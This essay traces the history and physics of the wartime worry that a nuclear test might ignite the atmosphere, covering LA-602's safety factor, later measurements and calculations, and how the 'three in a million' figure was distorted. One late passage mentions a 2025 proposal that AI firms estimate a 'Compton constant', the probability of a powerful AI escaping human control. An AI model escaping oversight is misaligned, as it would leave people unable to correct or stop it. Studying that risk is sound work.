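where Tₑ is the electron temperature in MeV. Near the speed of light electrons radiate more than this formula gives, and the loss becomes proportional to the average of (v/c) × (1 + E/mc²). In this expression v is the electron's speed, c is the speed of light, E is the electron's energy of motion and mc² is the energy equivalent of its mass, 0.511 MeV.

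At a nuclear temperature of 10 MeV, the electrons settle at about 0.45 MeV. The expression, averaged over their speeds, comes to 2.8, which gives a loss of about 2.1 MeV per microsecond. The gain, with the constant cross section, is 1.33 MeV per microsecond, so the loss is 1.6 times the gain.

Treating the nuclei and electrons as having different temperatures makes the danger look much greater. If the electrons were also at 10 MeV, the same formula would give a loss of about 45 MeV per microsecond, more than thirty times the gain. Konopinski and his colleagues could have reached this far more reassuring result by assuming a single temperature, but it would have been wrong because the nuclei cannot pass on their energy fast enough to heat the electrons that much.

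### The safety factor

LA-602 defines the safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. As long as this ratio stays above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out.

At low temperatures the safety factor is enormous because almost no nitrogen nuclei get through the barrier. Even at 1 MeV, the losses are hundreds of times the gains if the cross section follows Gamow's theory. The factor then falls quickly as more collisions have enough energy to cross the barrier. Once most of them do, the gain rises less steeply and approaches the figure for a constant cross section. According to the abstract, quoted by Wiescher, the safety factor falls to "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature", a decrease described there as disquieting.

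The margin against the gain physicists actually expected was wider than the factor of 1.6, because that factor was calculated from a deliberately exaggerated gain. Engineers often design a bridge to carry several times its expected load, but they usually start from a realistic load. To bring the factor down to 1 at 10 MeV, the cross section would have to be about 3.2 barns, 1.5 times the area of two touching nuclei, and every reaction would still have to release the full 17.7 MeV. LA-602 could not establish how much wider the actual margin was without measurements.

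Nitrogen is a poor fusion fuel compared with a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which is the easiest fuel to ignite. According to *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024), this mixture produces about 33 times as much power as it loses through bremsstrahlung at its best temperature, about 0.039 MeV. Its safety factor, as LA-602 defines it, would be about 0.03. Nitrogen produces only about 0.6 times as much power as it loses, even with exaggerated reactivity and a temperature more than 250 times as high.

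Nitrogen's larger charge makes this difference worse by both raising the barrier to fusion and increasing the radiation loss. An electron passing a nucleus radiates in proportion to the square of the nuclear charge, which is 49 for nitrogen and 1 for hydrogen. Nitrogen also has seven electrons per nucleus to hydrogen's one, so it radiates about 343 times as much for the same number of nuclei in the same space at the same electron temperature. This is why even traces of heavier elements cause trouble in fusion research. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* calculates that a 1 per cent impurity of oxygen multiplies the radiation loss by 1.77, and 1 per cent of tungsten by 97.

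Wiescher writes that the safety factor also decreases at higher density, and that this is why Teller worried about deep underwater tests. In the formulas above, however, density cancels out. Doubling it makes both nuclei and electrons meet nuclei twice as often, so the ratio stays the same. But higher density shortens the distance that particles and radiation can travel, so a smaller region can retain its energy, and a smaller bomb might be enough to heat it.

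### How large would the bomb have to be?

The calculation so far assumes that all the fusion energy stays in the hot region. This is wrong for a small region, because fast particles escape before they heat anything. LA-602 therefore examines how large the region would have to be and what bomb could heat it.

The alpha particles from nitrogen fusion travel furthest. Each carries about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released, since the lighter of two fragments takes most of the energy. In ordinary air, electrons would stop such a particle well within a metre. But at these temperatures the electrons are moving faster than the alpha particle, and they hardly slow it down. Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that it would give up its energy over about 57 metres, so they considered a sphere of air with that radius.

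The next table shows the energy needed to heat the sphere to a nuclear temperature of 10 MeV. The calculation uses the standard result that a nucleus in a hot gas has an average energy of one and a half times the temperature, or 15 MeV here. The electrons, at a temperature of 0.45 MeV, have an average energy of about 1 MeV each.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Volume of a sphere 57 metres in radius | 776,000 cubic metres |
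| Nuclei in that much air | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Electrons in that much air | 3 × 10³² |
| Energy of the nuclei | 6 × 10³² MeV |
| Energy of the electrons | 3 × 10³² MeV |
| Total energy | 9 × 10³² MeV, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ joules |
| Equivalent in TNT | about 34,000 megatons |
| Plutonium needed if all of it splits and all the energy heats this air | about 1,800 tonnes |
| Ratio to Trinity's yield | about 1.7 million |

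The mass follows from the energy of fission. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, close to Trinity's yield, which Wiescher and Langanke give as 20 kilotons. LA-602 gives a slightly smaller mass, about 1,500 tonnes. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, most of which did not split.

Even these figures assume an impossibly efficient bomb. Most of a fission bomb's energy becomes radiation inside the bomb, and LA-602 estimates that at most 1 per cent would be available to heat the nuclei in the air. At that efficiency, the bomb would need about 180,000 tonnes of plutonium and would have to be 170 million times as powerful as Trinity. A bomb that burned deuterium could be more dangerous for its size, because deuterium's small charge produces little bremsstrahlung, so less of the energy turns into radiation.

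The abstract, as quoted by Inside Science, refers to bombs "of the required volume (i.e., greater than 1,000 cubic meters)". This must be the volume of the bomb, because the 57-metre sphere of air is nearly 800 times that size. Plutonium and uranium weigh about 19 tonnes per cubic metre, so 180,000 tonnes would fill about 9,500 cubic metres. A deuterium bomb that burned completely and put all its energy into the air would need about 420 tonnes of fuel, or 2,500 cubic metres of the liquid. Both volumes are above 1,000 cubic metres, so that figure makes sense as a rounded lower limit.

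LA-602 also considers the case in which nitrogen fusion mainly produces carbon and oxygen. These nuclei have larger charges than alpha particles, so they give up their energy sooner, and heating a sphere of air only 7 metres in radius might be enough for ignition. The sphere's volume is 540 times smaller than in the alpha-particle case, so the energy needed to heat it falls to about 64 megatons. That is not far above the 50 megatons of the 1961 Soviet test, the largest explosion ever set off. No real bomb would put all its energy into the nuclei of the air beside it, but the size of the bomb required is much weaker protection against this reaction.

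The reaction would still fail because it loses energy faster than it produces it. If it produces carbon and oxygen, it releases only about 10.5 MeV, which raises the safety factor (the ratio of energy lost to energy produced) at 10 MeV from 1.6 to about 2.7. The loss rate is a separate argument from the size of the bomb and a more important one, because a larger bomb only produces a larger region of cooling air if the safety factor stays above 1.

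Batzel describes a computer calculation by a Livermore team that tested whether a 375-megaton explosion would ignite the air. The team simulated the release of this energy in a small fraction of a microsecond and assumed a nitrogen cross section five times the geometric value above the barrier. The simulated air still cooled through radiation, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the explosion's energy.

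### Compton scattering and trapped radiation

LA-602 uses the inverse Compton effect to answer the objection that a large enough region might avoid the losses by trapping the X-rays and staying hot, as the inside of a star does. In this form of Compton scattering, which Bethe had used against Teller's fusion fuel in 1942, fast electrons lose energy to light.

At an electron temperature of 0.45 MeV, a low-energy X-ray can gain more than ten times its original energy in one collision. The electrons supply all of that energy, then draw more from the nuclei.

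An X-ray travels roughly 40 metres through air between such collisions. In a small sphere, most X-rays leave without hitting anything, and bremsstrahlung accounts for nearly all the energy loss. In a larger sphere, they collide repeatedly on the way out and carry off more energy with each collision. The safety factor of 1.6 does not include this extra loss.

Konopinski and his colleagues also applied the effect to a burning front moving outward through the air. X-rays change direction at every collision, so the time they take to escape the heated layer behind the front increases with the square of the layer's thickness. As the layer thickens, they therefore have many more chances to take energy from the electrons. LA-602 concludes that this would put out the reaction within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

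If the region were so large that no radiation escaped, though, nuclei, electrons and radiation would reach the same temperature, and most of the energy would go into the radiation, as in Bethe's objection to the Super. Batzel calculates that burning all the nitrogen in a volume of air would bring it to a temperature of less than 0.0015 MeV, with over 99 per cent of the energy in radiation.

The figure is easy to check. If all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air fused and released 17.7 MeV per reaction, it would produce about 5.7 × 10¹³ joules. Light with that much energy in a cubic metre has a temperature of about 17 million degrees, or 0.0014 MeV. This is about 7,000 times lower than the 10 MeV at which the safety factor came closest to 1. Nitrogen nuclei almost never get through the barrier at such a temperature, so even the energy from fusing all the nitrogen would leave the air far too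 cold to sustain the reaction.

*Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, a later paper in *Physical Review A*, divides possible detonations into the same two kinds. In the first, the hot gas is at about the same temperature as the radiation passing through it, and in the second, the gas is much hotter. Air can't sustain either kind, because in the first, trapped radiation absorbs nearly all the energy, and in the second, escaping radiation carries energy away faster than fusion can replace it.

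## How sure could they have been in July 1945?

The physicists at Trinity had good reasons to expect that the air would not ignite, though LA-602 offered more thirteen months later. They had no measurement of how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, and nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before.

| Part of the argument | By 16 July 1945 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Electric repulsion between nuclei | Familiar physics since the 1930s | No important change |
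| Cross section of two nitrogen nuclei | No measurement | Measurements at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s |
| Radiation from hot electrons | Established theory, with some support from wartime experiments | No important change |
| Energy that hot electrons lose to light | Bethe's objection to the Super in 1942 | Los Alamos reports in 1945 and 1946, the first possibly before Trinity |
| Experience of nuclear explosions | None | Three by August 1945, and hundreds by the end of the 1960s |
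| Written argument about the air | Bethe's estimate and perhaps a report from 1943 | LA-602 in 1946 and a more general treatment in 1979 |

The project did measure some fusion reactions during the war. As Chadwick and Reed (2024) recount in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, Oppenheimer asked for the deuterium–tritium cross section in July 1942. A team at Purdue University measured it in 1943, and Los Alamos measured it again in 1945–46. Los Alamos also studied lithium from 1944. All of these were possible fuels for the Super. Nitrogen was useless as a fuel, and it was much harder to study because its large nuclear charge required a far more energetic beam.

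The work on the Super still gave indirect evidence about the air. According to Chadwick and Reed, Conant was telling Bush by October 1944 that a real Super was probably at least as distant as the fission bomb had been when he and Bush first heard of it. The delay came partly from giving fission priority, but also because deuterium had proved harder to ignite than the physicists had hoped in 1942. This was reassuring about the air, because nitrogen's electric barrier to fusion is far higher than deuterium's.

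Much less is known about what they wrote down. Oppenheimer summarised the Berkeley conference in an August 1942 memorandum that remains classified. Chadwick and Reed think it went to the project's leaders and write that it caused a stir in Washington, so it may be the document Serber remembered. In September Compton asked to show the group's ideas about a fusion bomb to Fermi, Wigner and the physicist Samuel Allison, whom he considered more practical than the Berkeley theorists. His superiors at first refused to let foreign-born scientists see them, but later agreed. Secrecy could have kept some of the best available critics from checking the work.

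### A simpler argument for one small bomb

LA-602 had to cover any bomb that anyone might build. The question at Trinity was narrower, and a cruder calculation can answer it.

Suppose all of Trinity's 20 kilotons had gone into heating air to 10 MeV, the temperature at which LA-602 gives its smallest safety factor. This is impossible in practice, but it is the worst case. The energy would have heated less than half a cubic metre of air, a ball about 50 centimetres in radius. Nitrogen nuclei at that temperature move at about 14,000 kilometres per second, so the ball would have begun to expand and share its heat with the surrounding air within about 30 billionths of a second.

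In that time, even with the exaggerated cross section of 2 barns, fusion would have added only about 0.04 MeV to the 15 MeV each nucleus already had. Most of that gain would also have escaped, because alpha particles travel about 57 metres at this temperature. The cross section would have had to be more than 300 times larger just for fusion to match the heat the bomb had supplied to the nuclei.

The uncertainty about the yield before the test hardly matters, because even if all six kilograms of plutonium had split, the ball would still have been less than a metre in radius. No known document shows that anyone made this calculation before Trinity, but it requires only the bomb's maximum energy and physics that was familiar by 1945. The case for safety at Trinity could therefore have been much stronger than the surviving wartime record suggests.

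### Teller's two verdicts

In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the Super igniting the atmosphere, because it would not concentrate energy more than an atomic bomb did. He rated Trinity riskier than the Super because the reasoning behind Trinity had relied on longer extrapolation.

Before Trinity, physicists had to predict how a bomb would behave from theory and laboratory experiments. Three atomic bombs had since exploded, but nobody had measured nitrogen. The extrapolation had become shorter mainly because physicists could now compare their predictions with real explosions.

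LA-602 supports Wellerstein's caution that Teller had a motive to make Trinity look riskier than the Super. Less than ten months after the letter, Teller put his name to LA-602's warnings about deuterium bombs and the "disquieting" fall in the safety factor. Those warnings are hard to reconcile with the letter's "not the remotest possibility". The letter is good evidence that Teller thought of Trinity's safety as an extrapolation, but it doesn't show how large he thought the risk had been.

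### The last page of LA-602

Bethe is quoted as saying in 1991 that the papers by Konopinski and his colleague "put the question really at rest", but LA-602 itself ends less firmly.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* assumes a simple, flat burning front moving through the air when it argues that Compton scattering would put out the reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote possibility that some "less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself, but they didn't describe one.

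They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres could still cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the ground and radioactive contamination. Fusing all the nitrogen in a sphere of air 300 metres in radius would release roughly 1.5 million megatons. Fusing only one per cent of it would release about 15,000 megatons, 300 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

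The bomb needed to start such a reaction would itself cause contamination. If it worked by fission, it would produce at least 1.7 million times as much fission debris as Trinity. At Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many Nagasaki-type bombs would give a lethal dose everywhere on Earth. On the assumptions he considered realistic, the number was so large that he compared it to allotting bombs to individual people. He warned that the estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20.

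Neutrons from later tests did change the air's nitrogen on a global scale, but through a different reaction that turned some of it into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot spread by itself because it uses up a neutron without releasing another. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 did not consider this reaction, and that the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere doubled in the 1960s. LA-602 did consider whether neutrons might carry on a chain reaction, but it did not examine the lasting contamination they could cause.

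LA-602 concludes that it would be unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to propagate. But Konopinski and his colleagues called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". They wanted a better measurement of the cross section, even though they thought a bomb could hardly heat air to 10 MeV.

### The official history

Hawkins dropped most of this caution when he wrote that science and common sense had assured that ignition was impossible. He wrote this in the Los Alamos part of the official history, which the laboratory later distributed as *Manhattan District History* (1961), by Hawkins, Truslow and Smith. According to a note at the front, the two volumes date from 1946 and 1947, and nobody had verified them for accuracy.

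Hawkins's main reason was sound, because it rested on the electric repulsion between nuclei, which is among the best-understood phenomena in physics. He still allowed a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth, because matter contains so much energy, but thought the general stability of matter in the universe was evidence against it. Exploding stars were an obvious problem for this argument. Hawkins answered that people generally believed the explosions got their energy from gravity, but admitted that almost nobody had any real knowledge of the subject.

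This belief was wrong for ordinary novae. Astronomers later found that a nova is a runaway fusion reaction in hydrogen on the surface of a white dwarf, a small, extremely dense star. Joliot's suggestion in 1935 that novae might be explosive nuclear reactions was closer to the truth. The error does not make the air more dangerous, because hydrogen on a white dwarf is squeezed so tightly that at first it can heat up without expanding and cooling. But runaway nuclear reactions do occur in the universe, and Hawkins had offered their supposed absence as a reason for confidence.

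### Measuring nitrogen at Oak Ridge

The measurement that LA-602 had asked for followed President Truman's announcement in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. According to a short history from Y-12, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, Alexander Zucker arrived there in August 1950 with a new doctorate. By November he and Royce Jones had built a source of nitrogen atoms with three electrons removed.

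Removing three electrons made the experiment much easier. A cyclotron uses a magnet to bend charged particles into a spiral while an electric field speeds them up. The energy they can reach in a machine of a given size and magnetic field rises with the square of their charge, so nitrogen with a charge of three can reach nine times the energy of nitrogen with a charge of one. The beam needs about 17 MeV to reach the top of the 8.6 MeV barrier, because when a moving nitrogen nucleus hits a stationary one, half its energy goes into carrying the pair forward.

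In the spring of 1951 Zucker began work on a larger, 63-inch cyclotron inside one of the magnets left over from uranium separation. It took about nine months to design and install. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then measured the reaction and concluded that its cross section was too small for atmospheric ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke add that the measured probability of fusion was below the geometric cross section that LA-602 had assumed.

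According to Y-12's account, this experiment cleared the hydrogen bomb for use, and Zucker worked on the ignition question from the start. But Zucker recalled that nobody told the experimenters directly why the figure was needed, which makes it less likely that a formal decision depended on his answer. Development of the bomb also went ahead before the result was available. The United States burned deuterium and tritium in the Greenhouse George test in 1951, probably while the cyclotron was still being built. The result did replace an assumption with a measurement, but it came more than six years after Trinity.

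### What would have to be different?

Dudley had called for a new calculation with modern computers. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory asked a more general question in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*: what would any nuclear detonation need in order to travel indefinitely through a thin, layered atmosphere or ocean? They concluded that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances". If the Earth fails to meet a necessary condition, the detonation cannot keep spreading, whatever the exact course of the burning, so their result largely answers the concern raised in LA-602 about a less simple mode of burning.

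They also calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one, about one in 300 hydrogen atoms instead of one in 6,000, could ignite if a bomb released 20 million megatons in it, a billion times Trinity's yield. Because the reaction requires two deuterium nuclei to collide, having twenty times as many of them makes these collisions 400 times as frequent.

Wood was a protégé of Teller, and both the 1979 calculation and LA-602 came from weapons laboratories. But Weaver and Wood published their calculation in *Physical Review A*, where any physicist could check it, while nobody outside the project could check the wartime argument.

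### What the big tests could prove

The test programme provided another check. The United States and the Soviet Union later exploded bombs hundreds and then thousands of times as powerful as Trinity, up to the Soviet test of 50 megatons in 1961. Wiescher and Langanke write that fear of a chain reaction persisted throughout the programme as yields grew, and that the 1961 explosion showed that even a bomb of that size did not create the conditions for ignition.

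Survival alone is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If a test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to record it, so anyone looking back would see only safe tests, whether the danger had been large or negligible. What the tests revealed about fireballs is better evidence. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the heated air at a few million degrees, where nitrogen nuclei have far too little energy to overcome the barrier to fusion.

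Their photograph of the Trinity fireball raises a possible objection to LA-602's first argument, which relies on air being transparent enough for radiation to escape. They note that the fireball was opaque 16 milliseconds after the explosion and held its heat in. But by then it was much too cool for nitrogen to fuse. Transparency matters at the far higher temperatures where fusion could release energy quickly.

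### Castle Bravo and the missing explanation

Nuclear tests could still surprise their designers. On 1 March 1954, the American Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll released 15 megatons, about twice the predicted yield.

The usual explanation is that Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction. The fusion fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. In this account, the designers treated the heavier form, lithium-7, as inert, although a fast neutron can split it, producing tritium and another neutron. The account appears in historians' work and in Los Alamos's own documents, and it would make Bravo a clear warning about overlooking a reaction.

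Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject it. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. One of the first published papers on the reaction, dated the same day as the test, suggested a cross section of 0.05 barns for one way of producing tritium. By July a colleague at Los Alamos had estimated 0.325 barns, close to the modern value of 0.302. But when Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos computer codes, they found that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. They asked Livermore to check, and its separate codes gave similar results.

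Their article gives the results of these calculations but not the details, so outsiders cannot fully check them. Still, neither laboratory confirmed the familiar story, though both had the opportunity to. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have had poor equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and doubt that anyone will ever fully understand the error.

Bravo is therefore good evidence that weapon designers could be wrong by a factor of two about their own device, but not that they overlooked an important reaction. The error is also more troubling without an explanation, because if a missing reaction had caused it, later physicists would at least have known what to look for.

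Deuterium and tritium provide a better example of a nuclear surprise. Chadwick and Reed explain that theory in 1942 gave physicists no reason to expect this pair to react much more readily than two deuterium nuclei. The cross section turned out to be about a hundred times larger. The cause is a resonance. At the right energy, the two nuclei match a natural state of the combined nucleus and become far more likely to react. Egon Bretscher, a Swiss-British physicist at Los Alamos, identified the resonance in 1945–46.

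Konopinski had suspected something like this. At the Berkeley conference he urged the others to consider tritium. Teller later called this an inspired guess, but Chadwick and Reed found that Konopinski had known of a 1938 experiment by Arthur Ruhlig at the University of Michigan, who reported signs that the reaction was "exceedingly probable". So when Konopinski later calculated the danger from nitrogen, he knew that a light nucleus might react much more readily than theory predicted.

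### Why the ignition argument was sturdier

Bravo's designers tried to predict the most likely yield. Many parts of their calculation had to be right at once, and an error in either direction would spoil the forecast. Konopinski and his colleagues had the easier task of setting an upper limit. If the true cross section was a tenth or a thousandth of the 2 barns they assumed, their conclusion was safer. Zucker and Reynolds found that the error was in this direction.

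The tritium resonance might seem to undermine this approach, because it raises the cross section to about 5 barns, several times the area of the two touching nuclei. A limit based on the size of the nuclei would have failed badly for that reaction. But quantum mechanics also sets a limit, which physicists knew in the 1930s. For head-on collisions, the reaction cross section cannot exceed

π × (λ/2π)²

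where λ is the wavelength associated with the colliding nuclei. Light, slow nuclei have long wavelengths. For deuterium and tritium at the energy where their reaction peaks, about 0.064 MeV, the limit is 8.6 barns, which leaves plenty of room for a large resonance. For two nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to reach the top of their barrier, it is about 0.01 barns. Glancing collisions add to this, but only while the nuclei pass close enough to touch, and the total comes to roughly the 2 barns in LA-602. A resonance like Bretscher's could not have pushed nitrogen far beyond that ceiling.

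The calculation is less protected against errors in the radiation loss. At 10 MeV the safety factor is only 1.6, so an error of a factor of two in the loss, as large as the error in Bravo's yield, would have brought it below 1. The exaggerated gain would have offset some or all of that error. At the temperatures Trinity could produce, the margin was so large that an error of a factor of two would not have changed the conclusion.

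Chadwick and Reed can call atmospheric ignition a "red herring" because they have eighty years of measurements and tests to draw on. In July 1945 the physicists had good reason for great confidence, given the strength of the electric barrier and the small size of the bomb. But they still had to trust that a handful of colleagues had not made a serious mistake in the argument itself, and they could not work out how likely that was from a limit on the nitrogen cross section.

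## Where does "three in a million" come from, and was it ever an estimate?

The figure of three in a million goes back to Pearl Buck's 1959 article on her interview with Arthur Compton, and no known wartime document contains it. Popular accounts of Trinity often say that the physicists calculated this as the chance that the bomb would destroy the world, and went ahead.

### What Buck wrote

Near the end of the article, in a passage that Inside Science reprints, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances of vaporizing the Earth had been "more than approximately three in one million". She continued: "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued."

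Three in a million therefore entered the story as a risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which Compton told Buck he would still have gone ahead. Buck also mentions the result of the calculation, but she doesn't attribute that remark to Compton or say who did the calculation or what number they got. Retelling the story in Nautilus, Ball cautiously writes that the scientists' estimate "allegedly satisfied" the threshold.

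It is hard to see what calculation Buck could have meant. The safety factor in LA-602 is a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which cannot be converted into odds. Bethe also reasoned in ratios in his March 1946 article. He wrote, for example, that hydrogen at 20 million degrees would take several billion years to burn, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁷. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", which nobody would say of a risk calculated to be just below the acceptable limit.

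The physicists did work with one kind of probability, the chance that two nitrogen nuclei tunnel through the electric barrier between them in a single collision. Compton or Buck may have mistaken a figure like that for the chance of the end of the world, but this is only a guess. According to Horgan, Bethe's explanation was that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. Buck quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, this sets the threshold at zero. Compton may have meant a chance large enough to worry about, and offered three in a million as an example of one too small to count. If so, the number was a figure of speech he used seventeen years after talking to Oppenheimer by the lake, not the result of a calculation.

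### Dudley, Bethe and the *Bulletin*

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, the radiation physicist whose article prompted the Livermore calculations, repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He described a chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He cited Buck for the figure "three parts in a million", but gave it as the probability of ignition.

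Bethe replied in the same magazine in 1976. He denied that there had ever been such a probability and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He added that there were plenty of good reasons to oppose nuclear war without inventing one.

Dudley accepted some of the criticism in a second letter but raised new possibilities, including a reaction between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the sea. Bernard Feld, the editor, then ended the exchange. He pointed out that this reaction needs conditions like those inside the Sun, and joked that another answer from Bethe might start "a chain reaction which we could probably not contain".

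Batzel told an official at the federal energy agency in December 1975 that his staff at the Livermore laboratory had simulated a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the natural concentration of deuterium. Fusion added 0.006 per cent to the explosion's energy and then stopped. It did not spread even in a simulated sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen. Batzel, like Bethe, called ignition impossible.

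Bethe had been more guarded soon after the war. Time reported that he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee it seemed "extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of a bomb setting off the air or the ocean. He meant that ignition was probably impossible, rather than possible but unlikely, and he allowed that physicists might be wrong about that. By 1976 he had much more evidence, including the Oak Ridge measurement and hundreds of nuclear explosions, and he no longer qualified the claim.

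### How the number changed

Later writers altered the number. In 2015 Horgan wrote that, according to Buck, Compton had approved the Trinity test after calculating that the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million, which is one-ninth of three in a million. Horgan repeated the figure in 2023, when the film *Oppenheimer* came out.

His version also has Compton doing the calculation and approving the test. But Buck had written about whether the project should continue, Bethe said Compton never saw the calculations, and Los Alamos ran the test, not Compton's laboratory in Chicago.

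In May 2025 the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported a proposal that AI companies calculate what it called the Compton constant, the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. The article explains the name in a sentence that matches Horgan's almost word for word, including the figure of one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* then took the figure from the Guardian.

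The proposal came from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper on how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones. They give a third figure, less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 3 in 100,000. They call the story apocryphal, but in the next sentence they treat it as fact, saying that Compton's estimate led him to support the test. The extra factor of ten may be just a slip in the exponent.

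A blog post, *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), says the Guardian should have written three in one million, "as Tegmark's paper correctly says", referring to the paper on AI supervision that Max Tegmark co-wrote. But in October 2025 that paper gave 3 in 100,000, so unless an earlier version was different, the post is also wrong about what the paper said.

| Version | Figure | What it describes |
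|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | About 3 in 1 million | The risk above which Compton would have stopped, with a result "slightly less" |
| Dudley, 1975 | Slightly less than 3 in 1 million | The probability of ignition |
| Horgan, 2015 and 2023 | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | The odds that Compton calculated before approving the test |
| The Guardian and PC Gamer, 2025 | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | The same |
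| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Less than 3 in 100,000 | An estimate by Compton and his colleagues |

The largest figure is ninety times the smallest. Someone would normally catch an error of that size by checking the number against the original calculation, but here nobody has one.

### Can an impossible event have a probability?

One of the two claims in Bethe's reply to Dudley is that ignition is not a matter of chance. This is clearly right, because air either can sustain a fusion reaction or cannot.

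But people also use probabilities to describe how sure they are, even about fixed facts. The millionth decimal digit of pi is not random, but someone who doesn't know it should still give each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten. A physicist in 1945 could assign a probability to ignition in the same sense, as a measure of how far to trust the reasoning against it.

Bethe's other claim, that ignition is impossible, was the conclusion of that reasoning, so it is only as reliable as the reasoning. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reflects this, perhaps unintentionally, when it describes the physicists as finding the risk to be "zero with reasonable certainty".

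Bethe acknowledged the distinction at the end of his 1946 article. He allowed that some scientists might see a "remote chance" that the concepts of theoretical physics were false at some point, and that this might invalidate the predictions. He didn't try to estimate that chance, but he wrote that it was immeasurably smaller than the danger of a nuclear war, which was his main concern.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

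Three researchers at Oxford later turned this remote chance into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific risk estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The possibility that it is unsound, or argument-level uncertainty, has to be added. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

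P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first product is the risk if the argument holds, and the second is the risk if it fails.

Suppose a safety study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The study looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, which is a thousand times the study's figure, so that figure barely affects the reader's overall estimate of the risk.

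For Trinity, Bethe's claim of impossibility makes P(X | A) zero, so the first product disappears. Suppose that the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it was flawed, the air had a 1 in 100 chance of igniting. The risk would be

0 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. This is more than three times the threshold that Buck attributed to Compton, even though the physicists' own answer was zero.

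Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds: an inadequate theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. Teller's original alarm is an example of a faulty calculation, since Bethe found unjustified assumptions in it. The theory of electric repulsion was the most secure part of the case against ignition. The model was less secure, and LA-602 left open the possibility of some "less simple mode of burning".

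J. R. McNally suggested one such mode, a chain reaction in which fast particles from one fusion cause the next before they slow down to the speed of the surrounding gas. A calculation that assumes the usual spread of speeds in a hot gas would miss it. Batzel reported that Livermore had dropped this assumption and still found no growing chain, partly because the fast particles slow down too quickly and partly because other reactions absorb them. Physicists can reduce argument-level uncertainty in this way, with one person naming a possible gap and another checking it.

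### Where would the inputs come from?

The worked example is weak because both of its inputs are invented. Ord and colleagues try to base the chance of a flaw on records of scientific error. One study of a large database of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff, who know that a mistake can kill, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

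These records make 1 in 1,000 look reasonable or even generous for an ordinary paper. But the case against ignition at Trinity rested mainly on electric repulsion between nuclei, which physicists understood far better than anyone understands a typical question in medicine. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may have lower error rates.

The physics in a safety study can still be wrong. Ord and colleagues discuss an analysis of whether a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State could destroy the Earth. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found that earlier work had wrongly counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. The argument from safe nuclear tests has the same weakness.

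After correcting the flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The other input, the chance of disaster given a flaw, matters just as much because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give that chance.

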